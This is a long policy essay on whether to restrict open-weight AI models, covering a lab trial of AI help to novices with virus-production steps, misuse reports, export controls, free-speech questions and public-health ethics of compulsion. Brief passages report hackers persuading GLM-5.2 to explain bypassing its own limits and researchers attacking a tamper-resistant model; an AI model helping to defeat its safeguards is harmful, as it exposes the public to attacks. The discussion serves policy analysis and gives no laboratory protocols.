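A high score on written biology questions, such as the fine-tuned gpt-oss got, doesn't show that a person could use the model's advice. Making a virus takes manual skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, and a beginner may not notice when the model is wrong.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measures uplift, the improvement in a person's success that comes from using a model, instead of testing models alone. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a technical background and programming experience worked on coding tasks. But all the tasks were on a computer, so a participant could do well without doing any laboratory work.

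For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area to work in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants produced a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They got safety training but no instruction in the methods, and the staff who judged their work didn't know who had used AI.

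The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first difference is one person and could easily be chance. The second just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third passed it. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them.

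Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from these models, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would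 still worry a government.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Two in five people with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, so more practised users might have got more help from the models.

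The trial is relevant to open-weight models because its participants used served models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which is roughly what someone gets from an open-weight model of the same ability. Open-weight models of that ability now exist. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, four months after the trial ended. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

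That means the models in the trial are now less capable than models anyone can download. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and specialised biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they practised the steps separately and did not have to combine them into one project. Someone working alone would have to find money, equipment and a place to work without attracting attention.

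### Why a small effect could still matter in biology

Defenders can repair software in days and send the repair to millions of machines overnight, but they can't protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. An infection may spread for days or weeks before anyone notices symptoms, and doctors then have to identify the cause. Scientists have to design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it in quantity and persuade people to take it. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after researchers published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A lag of four to seven months between served and open-weight models leaves defenders little time to prepare for a particular threat, and they may not know in advance which pathogen to expect.

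This is why some people would restrict the most capable weights even if the chance of an attack is tiny. The formula for added harm also works with deaths instead of dollars. Here is an example for a single year, with invented numbers:

| Assumptions | Extra successful attacks per year | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts, 0.1% succeed without the model, 1.4 times as many with it, a million deaths each | 0.04 | 40,000 |
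| The same, but 2.6 times as many succeed with the model | 0.16 | 160,000 |
| The same as the first row, but the model makes no difference | 0 | 0 |
| The same as the first row, but only five attempts | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| The same as the first row, but other defences stop three quarters of attempts | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The two multipliers are Hong and colleagues' estimate and its upper limit, so the first three rows are all compatible with the best trial available. The other assumptions are even less certain. Very few people have both the wish to kill at random and the patience for months of laboratory work, and nobody knows how many would try if it became easier. A million deaths would require a pathogen that spreads well, which is harder to make than the harmless virus in the trial. Applying 1.4 to a whole attack is also a guess, because Hong and colleagues estimated it for single tasks. If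 a model helped equally with five tasks that all had to succeed, the chance of completing all five could rise more than fivefold (1.4⁵). If the model didn't help with the hardest task, such as obtaining the materials, the overall effect could be close to zero.

An estimate like this also leaves out lives that open models might save through medical research, and it assumes attackers couldn't get the same help from another model. It is most useful for showing which assumption matters most. People who agree about a model's abilities can produce estimates of deaths that differ a hundredfold because they disagree about the number of would-be attackers.

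Several measures could lower the total without changing the model. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening targets the step of obtaining DNA, which Hong and colleagues left out by giving participants ready-made fragments. It works against users of served models, users of open-weight models, and people who use no AI. But an attacker may look for a company that doesn't screen, or divide an order among several companies. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would reduce the deaths from an attack that succeeded.

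### What is known about actual misuse

Served models have a longer public record of misuse than open-weight models, largely because their providers report it. The most dramatic hacking case, the July break-in at Hugging Face, came from a test of OpenAI's models rather than from a criminal customer.

The evidence on open-weight language models is mostly talk so far. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes security consultant Jason Baker, who had seen hackers in Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. The founder of another security company told Axios that GLM-5.2 could help intruders move through a network much as an expert would. This is good evidence of interest and ability, but neither source describes a victim. The harm from altered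 open-weight image generators is much better documented.

Known cases don't establish that criminals prefer served models, because private use of an open-weight model leaves no records for a provider to search, and an attack usually won't reveal which model the criminal used. Suppose 100 criminals use served models and 100 use open-weight models. If providers catch 30 of the first group and police learn which model was used by two of the second, there will be 30 known cases involving served models and two involving open-weight models, even though the amount of misuse was the same.

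The lack of cases doesn't show that hidden misuse is common either. It is stronger evidence about some harms than others. A large outbreak from an engineered virus would be obvious whatever tools its makers had used, so the absence of one is evidence that such attacks have been rare. An increase in ordinary ransomware is much harder to interpret, because criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI.

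Hosting companies could fill part of this gap, but so far they don't seem to monitor use closely. When Ament and colleagues spent weeks building attacks on browsers with GLM-5.3, no provider's safeguards interrupted the work, including Z.AI's. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but they say nothing else distinguished them from real attackers.

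## Could limits on open release be enforced, and what would they cost?

A government can stop a developer on its own territory from publishing a model's weights, but once they are published, it can only make copies harder to find and run, which deters casual users far more than determined ones. A rule made in one country also does not reach developers in other countries, and most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China.

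The losses from a restriction depend mainly on how many models it covers. Restricting all open weights would take cheap, private and independent AI away from many people who intend no harm. Restricting only the models that fail a test for dangerous abilities would take away much less, though more than it first seems, because a model that excels at programming is usually good at hacking too and so may fail the test.

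### Stopping a release before it happens

Before release, one company controls every authorised copy, so a regulator deals with only one party. The regulator can demand tests, a delay or a licence, and punish a company that publishes anyway. Companies with customers and staff to protect usually obey such orders. Anthropic complied with the June 2026 export directive even though that meant shutting off two served models for everyone.

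Limits on open release would not stop foreign developers, or thieves and leakers such as whoever spread Meta's first LLaMA. Anthropic, in its position on open-weight models, also argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army, and that a rule on publication would not cover it.

In January 2025, the United States issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations but left out open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in the LessWrong forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

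Because of this exclusion, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one trusted customer abroad, but not to publish them to the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the controls would give affected countries a reason to turn to open models as a way around them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, so nobody learned how strong that incentive would have been. Any future rule that restricts the private transfer of weights but exempts free publication would have the same flaw, because it would favour publication, which a developer can't undo.

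### Download sites and rented computers

Many people download open weights from Hugging Face, and a government could order the site to take a model down. That would stop people who won't look far for it, but others could turn to ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs, or to a file-sharing network, where users send pieces of a file directly to each other. The French company Mistral has published models that way. The size of the files is hardly an obstacle either. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, which would take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit a second, the speed of a fast home connection.

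A takedown order would also have to cover altered copies. A site can recognise an exact copy by a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the code. To catch fine-tuned or compressed versions, the site would have to compare the weights themselves, a big task with more than two million public models.

Hosting companies are a better target for enforcement when the model is very large, since few people own the hardware to run one. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that someone who wants a banned model would need either a platform like Hugging Face or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these companies.

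How well a hosting company could enforce a ban on a model depends on what it sells. A company that runs Kimi K3 for customers knows which model it is running, so it could easily stop offering it. A company that only rents out processors usually doesn't know what a customer loads onto them. To find out, it would have to inspect files that may include patient records or trade secrets. It could more easily check who the customer is, which would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't show whether the customer was running a banned model.

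The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, found that China gets around controls on AI chips by using them through the cloud. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a regulation to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing (Kurland et al., 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Enforcing it will presumably require cloud companies to know more about their customers, and enforcing a rule on dangerous open-weight models would require the same.

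Rules on cloud companies wouldn't affect anyone who owns enough processors, rents from a foreign host, or uses a model small enough for a laptop. They could slow a criminal who needs a model as large as Kimi K3, but they would do almost nothing to prevent sexual images of real people, because the image generators involved run on ordinary computers.

### Companies that build on the models

Governments can also bar their own agencies, or businesses generally, from using certain models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, lists procurement bans among the main American responses so far, along with technical defences against distillation and support for domestic competitors.

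Such bans are fairly easy to enforce, since agencies keep records and companies fear fines and lost contracts. But they reach almost nobody who would misuse a model, because criminal gangs don't bid for government work. Use bans make more sense against other worries, such as hidden flaws in a foreign model or dependence on its supplier.

They could still affect misuse indirectly. Moonshot's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, and if American businesses couldn't use Kimi K3, Moonshot would have less to gain from publishing the model's successor. MacCarthy wants to use this pressure deliberately by barring any model, foreign or domestic, from the American market unless it complies with US safety rules. The pressure would be weaker on a developer that publishes for prestige or has other markets.

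### Chips and other chokepoints

Chip controls act earliest, before a developer has trained the model. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has loosened the restrictions at times. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products and began deciding case by case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

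It is hard to tell how much the controls have achieved. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding workarounds. The House committee found that China also buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who say their country is about two years behind because it lacks computing power. AISI measured a much smaller gap in hacking, of four to seven months, so a shortage of chips evidently doesn't translate directly into weaker models.

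The controls also can't single out open models, because the same processors can train a served model or an open one. They may even encourage publication. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China offset its chip shortage, partly by giving domestic chipmakers a model to optimise their products for. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues more generally that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when developers everywhere adapt one another's open releases.

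Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and only there. A chokepoint is a place that many people have to pass through and that a government can control. Weights stop being a chokepoint once they are public. American export law generally exempts technology that anyone can obtain freely, and even without that exemption, officials couldn't inspect a download between two foreign countries. Governments can still control advanced chips, computing time in data centres and unpublished weights, because people can't copy these freely.

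The same reasoning applies to sanctions on a developer. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that Khawam has separately outlined phased, escalating sanctions against Chinese distillation of American models. One available tool is the Entity List, which names organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips, but it wouldn't by itself forbid anyone to download Kimi K3. The United States put Z.AI on the list in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to Zhou, the United States had not listed any company over distillation as of mid-October 2026.

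Financial sanctions could go further and forbid dealings with a developer, but the statute behind most of them exempts "informational materials", so a court would have to decide whether that includes weights. The same Lawfare article objects that all these tools restrict what goes into Chinese AI without changing the incentives to build it. While officials in Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to attract developers with rewards such as computing vouchers.

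### Would a ban stop only the law-abiding?

The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects a US ban to stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because weights spread around the world within minutes and criminals abroad would download them. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though some people break those laws too. He argues that if reputable sites and cloud companies drop a model, it becomes part of the dark web and most people won't bother with it.

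R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls an ability or only who can use it easily. MacCarthy could agree that it only controls who can use the ability easily and still defend the ban, since making something hard to use often prevents harm.

His examples don't all support him equally well. Guns are physical objects, so seizing one reduces the supply, whereas deleting a copy of a model leaves every other copy intact. Abuse images are a closer match because they are files. Laws against them haven't eliminated them, but each time the law stops someone from sharing or viewing an image, it prevents some harm to the victim. The same is true of a tool for making sexual images of real people, but not of a model that could help make a dangerous virus, because one determined user with one copy might do nearly all the damage.

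The damage a ban prevents depends on which attackers it stops. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open-weight model causes ten extra successful cyberattacks a year. Casual criminals carry out eight, at a cost of $1 million each, and organised groups carry out two, at $50 million each. A ban that stops every casual criminal and no organised group prevents 80% of the attacks but only $8 million of the $108 million in damage, or about 7%. If all ten attacks cost the same, it would prevent 80% of the damage.

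MacCarthy is therefore right that a ban doesn't need to be perfect, but the case for an imperfect ban is strongest where many people each do limited harm. It is weaker for the rare, catastrophic attacks that people most often cite when calling for restrictions. A ban could still help against those attacks if it made the organised groups behind them slower or easier to catch.

MacCarthy calls a general ban on open weights a terrible idea. He would bar only models that have failed a safety assessment, and would assess open and served models alike.

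### Rules that stop at the border

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models. All four are Chinese, so an American rule on release would bind Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Thinking Machines but not the companies that made them.

The effect of such a rule depends on how soon a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model. In the invented example used earlier to explain marginal risk, a release caused one extra successful attack a year until an equally useful model appeared. If an American ban blocks the release and a Chinese company publishes an equivalent a month later, the ban prevents about 0.08 attacks. If both countries hold such models back for three years, they prevent three attacks. If the Chinese model is already out, the ban prevents none and only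 leaves users with fewer American models to choose from.

The June 2026 directive is a small example of how foreign developers respond. According to another article in Lawfare, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run, regardless of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of the risk of export controls. The article treats all three announcements as responses to the directive. The directive may explain their timing and advertising, but it can't have led Z.AI to develop GLM-5.2, because training such a model takes longer than a day.

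China may impose limits of its own. CNAS (2026) reports that in July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reports that these would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps. The controls would exempt technology that developers have already made public, and exports of open-source technology would get simpler licensing.

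The draft would thus treat served models more leniently than models that leave the country. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API but might need a licence to give them the weights. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* describes the proposal as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang had already described China as moving towards a tiered system, in which developers release basic models freely, the state reviews frontier models, and the most sensitive ones stay in the country. But simpler licensing for open source suggests that Beijing wants most releases to continue. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

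If China restricted its most dangerous models, an American rule on the same abilities would be much more useful, and vice versa. MacCarthy thinks the two countries could cooperate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, as long as their shared interest is clear, narrow and technical. He notes that they already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. In September, they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. An agreement would still have to define which models it covers. Existing international export control standards offer little help, because it is open to interpretation whether they apply to AI models at all, according to SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*.

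### Are weights speech?

An American rule might also fail in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights count as speech, a law requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the opinion, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for copying DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did when someone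 ran it.

These cases apply poorly to weights. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody reads Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion numbers that way. However, researchers do study weights with software, and a developer may publish them partly to share what it has learned. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They nevertheless class a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint, and they think an agency would need authority from Congress and would have to act fast. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats the status of weights as unresolved.

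In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems wise. Courts could strike down a system without these protections just when the government needs it, and the protections would also make it harder for officials to favour one company over another.

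American law's standard set of such protections for licensing comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the law allows the ban, and the judge must rule promptly.

The deadline is the hardest part to apply to weights. A wrongly delayed film can still open later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that an agency approved because the agency ran out of time. A legislature could reduce this risk by starting the review period only when the developer submits complete test results, including those from adversarial fine-tuning. Z.AI's tests of GLM-5.3 took two weeks, so this need not add much delay. The judge would also need a way to examine evidence about weapons without publishing it.

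Mark and Scher cite the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for an administrative system. A case under that act shows how quickly a restraint on publication can lose its purpose. In 1979 the US government obtained an order that stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later it dropped the case because a newspaper had published similar information, so the judges never had to settle the constitutional question. A lawsuit over a model's release could end the same way if a foreign developer released an equivalent while the case was pending.

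The speech problem is most serious for rules on developers and download sites, because they publish the weights. Rules on who may rent processors or buy chips raise it much less, which is another reason to consider them even though they are less precise.

### What people would lose

The costs of a ban on all open weights differ greatly from those of a rule that covers only models with dangerous abilities:

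| Benefit of open weights | Loss if the rule covers all of them | Loss if it covers only dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and lower prices | Most of the pressure that free models put on prices | Pressure from the most capable free models |
| Private and offline use | Nearly all use of new models on one's own machines | Mainly demanding work, such as analysing a cyberattack |
| Research that needs weights | Most of it outside large AI companies | Research on the most capable models, unless vetted researchers get copies |
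| Freedom from foreign providers | A way to keep a model that no one can switch off | The most capable models, though older ones remain |
| Dispersal of power | Control over new models passes to the companies that serve them | The same, but only for the most capable models |

Neither rule would take away copies that people already have, so the losses would grow gradually as those models became outdated.

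The evidence on price is mostly anecdotal. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes an American founder who cut his personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing by switching to open models, though that presumably excludes the cost of a computer and electricity. Lindy, a company that makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. Frank also mentions reports that some companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on closed models. Several hosts can sell access to the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than the others, and providers of served models have to compete with that price. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban on Chinese models to high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices and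 reduced choice for American buyers.

Running a model on one's own hardware has benefits besides secrecy. Brookings points out that sending a request to a data centre and back adds perhaps tens of milliseconds, too long for steering a car or a rescue drone, and that a model on the device keeps working when the connection fails. Most such models have to be small, so a rule limited to dangerous abilities would affect almost none of them. Security work like Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack is the exception, because it requires a large and capable model, the kind that a narrow rule would be most likely to cover.

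Researchers also need weights to test whether a model's safeguards last. Qi and colleagues were able to attack the tamper-resistant TAR model because its developers had published it. Brookings similarly argues that openness helps security, because anyone can examine an open model, while only the developer's staff examine the inner workings of a closed one. A developer could instead give copies to vetted researchers, as Meta tried to do with LLaMA, but it would then be choosing who could scrutinize its model. Researchers in poorer countries might also find it harder to get approval than those at famous universities.

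For governments and companies outside the United States and China, the most important benefit of open weights may be that nobody can take the model away. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models after the June directive. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that wide adoption of these models could change which countries rely on which.

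This independence has limits. A Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its own network. Weights are easier to leave than a network, since a user can switch to another model without replacing physical equipment. But a country that relies on Chinese releases still depends on China for the next one. If Beijing stops the releases, that country keeps a working model but falls further behind every few months. A ban on American open weights would worsen this dependence by removing the main alternative.

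The argument about power rests on how few companies provide the leading served models. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' production use of AI through APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models and would benefit from rules that favour them. Brookings fears that such concentration would help dominant companies shape regulation to keep rivals out. Companies with money at stake also raise many of these concerns, including those behind Microsoft's July industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Their financial interest doesn't make the concerns wrong, and companies that serve their models have just as much reason to exaggerate the dangers of open ones.

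Frank warns that a licensing system would effectively close all models. That would happen if every release needed a licence that took a year and cost millions of dollars, but not if the rule let most developers publish after a cheap test and stopped only those whose models failed a harder one. Özcan and colleagues recommend tiers of access instead of a choice between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

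Even a narrow rule could have serious drawbacks, depending on the ability it targets. If filtering works as well in large models as in small ones, a developer whose model failed a biology test could filter out the dangerous knowledge and then publish the model. The filtered model would be less useful mainly to vaccine researchers. Hacking skill is harder to separate from a model's other abilities, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A strict limit on hacking skill would probably apply to the open-weight models that programmers most want to use, and to more of them each year as ordinary models improved.

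## When does public-health ethics justify compulsion?

Public-health officials often have to decide whether to restrict people who intend no harm, such as a cook who carries typhoid without symptoms. Most writers on public-health ethics accept compulsion if it prevents serious harm to others and no milder measure would work about as well. The case for it tends to be strongest when people can't control the harm themselves, because advice and voluntary precautions then achieve little. But lack of control is not enough on its own, since hardly anyone would quarantine people for common colds, which spread despite everyone's care.

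### Coercion and the presumption in favour of liberty

Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, define coercion as using a credible threat to keep someone from doing something. The threat can be a fine, jail or the loss of a benefit. Australia, for example, stops welfare payments and childcare subsidies to parents who refuse to vaccinate their children. Physical force goes further because it leaves the person no choice. A policy can also lead people to coerce each other without any threat from the state, as when a church demands a "voluntary" HIV test from couples who want to marry.

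Public-health ethics usually starts from a presumption in favour of liberty, which Johnson and colleagues take from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. Other things being equal, it is better to leave people free, so anyone who wants to coerce them must give reasons that outweigh the loss of freedom. If the evidence for a coercive measure is no better than the evidence against it, the measure should not be imposed.

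Some ethicists reject a strong presumption against coercion. Johnson, Abdool Karim and Silva (2026) argue in *Beyond Good and Bad* that "coercion" only describes how a policy works and doesn't make it wrong. They compare two American policies from the COVID-19 pandemic. States closed schools, which took away parents' option of sending their children, and officials later ordered schools to reopen, which meant teachers who stayed away risked losing their jobs. Both policies were coercive, but the loud complaints about coercion came with the reopening. The three ethicists think the dispute was really about whether children's education should come before teachers' health, and that talk of coercion hid this.

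This disagreement matters more at the start of an outbreak, when officials know little and the burden of proof can decide whether compulsion is justified. When the evidence is good, both sides look at what a policy achieves and whether it is fair.

### The harm principle

The best-known limit on coercion is the harm principle from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that only preventing harm to others can justify compelling a competent adult. People sometimes treat this necessary condition as sufficient, but Mill did not. He pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, and he didn't think society should protect the losers.

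Feinberg turned the harm principle into a positive reason for compulsion. He held that there is always a good reason for a criminal law if it would probably reduce harm to others, and if probably no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values. The harm must also be substantial and avoidable. Even then, a stronger reason against the law can outweigh the reason for it.

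Whether compulsion is justified also depends on consent. *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) explains that, for Mill, conduct doesn't count as harming others if they freely agreed to the risk. The paper sorts risky behaviour by who bears the harm and whether the person acts voluntarily, meaning competently, with adequate information and free of controlling influences. If the harm falls on others, the state may step in either way. If it falls on the person taking the risk, the case for stepping in depends on whether they are acting voluntarily. Stopping a confused patient from taking the wrong pills is easy to justify, but overriding an informed adult for their own good is strong paternalism, which is very hard to justify in a liberal democracy.

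The boundary between harm to oneself and harm to others is easy to manipulate. An injured motorcyclist who wore no helmet may cost taxpayers money and upset the rescue crew, and someone could cite such effects to justify almost any paternalistic rule as protection of others. Childress and colleagues therefore want proof that the effects on others are significant enough to outweigh the person's liberty.

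### Harm beyond individual control

People can lose control over a harm in two ways. The person who causes it may be unable to contain it by taking care, and the people exposed may be unable to avoid it by their own choices.

People can spread infections even when they are careful. According to *Invisible epidemics*, the German microbiologist Robert Koch observed in the late nineteenth century that healthy people could pass on cholera, typhoid and malaria. Such carriers may not know they are infectious. Even those who know may be unable to prevent every infection, because careful washing can still miss something.

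A patient who needs a blood transfusion can't inspect the blood for HIV and may die without the transfusion. Childress and colleagues think this kind of reason makes it easy to justify mandatory screening of donated blood, but not of the whole population. Most people can reduce their own risk of catching HIV, and a universal programme would invade the privacy of millions who pose no danger.

Milder measures may not be enough when carriers or bystanders can't control the risk. If carriers can't avoid infecting others by taking care, hygiene lessons won't be enough, and officials may have to keep them away from certain jobs or from other people. A public warning won't be enough if bystanders can't protect themselves, and because they haven't agreed to the risk, Mill's harm principle gives the state a reason to act. These reasons don't depend on the carrier being guilty, so someone who caught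 a disease through no fault of their own may have to give up more freedom than a careless person whose behaviour is easy to correct. That is a good reason to compensate the blameless carrier.

| Case | Can people avoid causing harm by taking care? | Can others protect themselves? | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without a seat belt | Yes, and the harm falls mostly on the driver | They face little of the risk | A fine |
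| Second-hand smoke | Yes, by smoking elsewhere | Not if they work in a smoky bar | No smoking in shared indoor spaces |
| Refusing a vaccine | Partly, since some infections spread before symptoms appear | Many can get vaccinated, but some are too young or too ill | A condition of attending school or doing certain jobs |
| Possible exposure to a dangerous infection | Often not, since they may not know whether they have it | Not reliably | Quarantine for a limited time |

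Seat-belt laws don't fit the pattern, because they compel people who could easily protect themselves. *Public health* (2007), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British ethics body, attributes public acceptance of these laws to their small burden and obvious benefit. That makes them a mild form of paternalism. The report also opposes coercing adults into healthy lives, so its approval of seat-belt laws seems an exception that it doesn't fully explain.

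Smokers can protect others from second-hand smoke by stepping outside, so the state can ban smoking in shared rooms without banning it altogether. Quarantine restricts people much more, because those who may be infected carry the danger with them. It also confines many people who turn out to be healthy. Officials can justify quarantine more easily if the disease is severe and the confinement lasts only as long as the infection could take to appear.

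### When voluntary precautions fail

Mary Mallon, an Irish immigrant, worked as a cook for families in New York and showed no signs of typhoid. In 1909 a court heard that the disease had broken out in seven of the eight families she had recently worked for, usually within a few weeks of her arrival. *The Budapest Congress*, a news column from the time, reported at least 26 cases. The judge expressed sympathy for Mallon but said the court had to protect the community.

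By then she had spent about two years in a cottage on an island. Cannon (2024), in *Public Health as If People Mattered*, emphasises that police had arrested her by force and without a warrant, and that she never had a trial. *Bacilli Carriers and Their Relation to Public Health*, an early medical account that doesn't name her, reports that doctors found typhoid bacteria in her body most of the time and that every treatment failed. Officials eventually released her on condition that she report to them regularly, take precautions and never work as a cook again.

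Mallon went back to cooking. In 1915 investigators found her working under a false name in the kitchen of a maternity hospital, where about 25 people had caught typhoid and two had died. The city returned her to the island, where she stayed until her death 23 years later.

Mallon couldn't stop carrying the bacteria, but she could have prevented most of the danger by giving up cooking for work. The first detention is hard to defend because officials locked her up before trying to keep her out of kitchens. By 1915 they had tried that and failed, so they had a much better argument for stricter control. But 23 years is a very long time to detain her, and the city left hundreds of other known healthy carriers free.

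It had also asked Mallon to give up her best source of income. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that British authorities are more likely to keep an infected food worker away from work than to detain them, and that the worker may receive compensation for lost earnings. Nobody knows whether such payments would have stopped Mallon from working as a cook, but they would have made complying easier.

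### Tests for a compulsory measure

Childress and colleagues propose five conditions for public-health measures that infringe liberty or another important value. In the same year, the Canadian physician Ross Upshur published a similar list that also includes a duty to help or compensate those who bear the burden. NCCHPP's *Adapted Summary of a Public Health Ethics Framework* (2016) sets out Upshur's list. The table applies the conditions from both lists to a proposal to detain people with tuberculosis until they finish treatment.

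| Test | Question about the proposal |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Would detention probably reduce the spread of tuberculosis? |
| Necessity | Would payments for completing treatment work as well? |
| Least restrictive means | If some patients need supervision, could they get it at home? |
| Proportionality | Do the infections prevented outweigh months of lost liberty? |
| Public justification | Can officials give reasons that the patients could in principle accept? |
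| Support for those restricted | Will patients get good care and help with lost income? |

A measure has to pass all of these tests. Detention might be very effective and still fail if paying patients would persuade nearly all of them to finish treatment. *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means* gives a similar example: voluntary vaccination is preferable to a mandate as long as it doesn't let the disease spread more.

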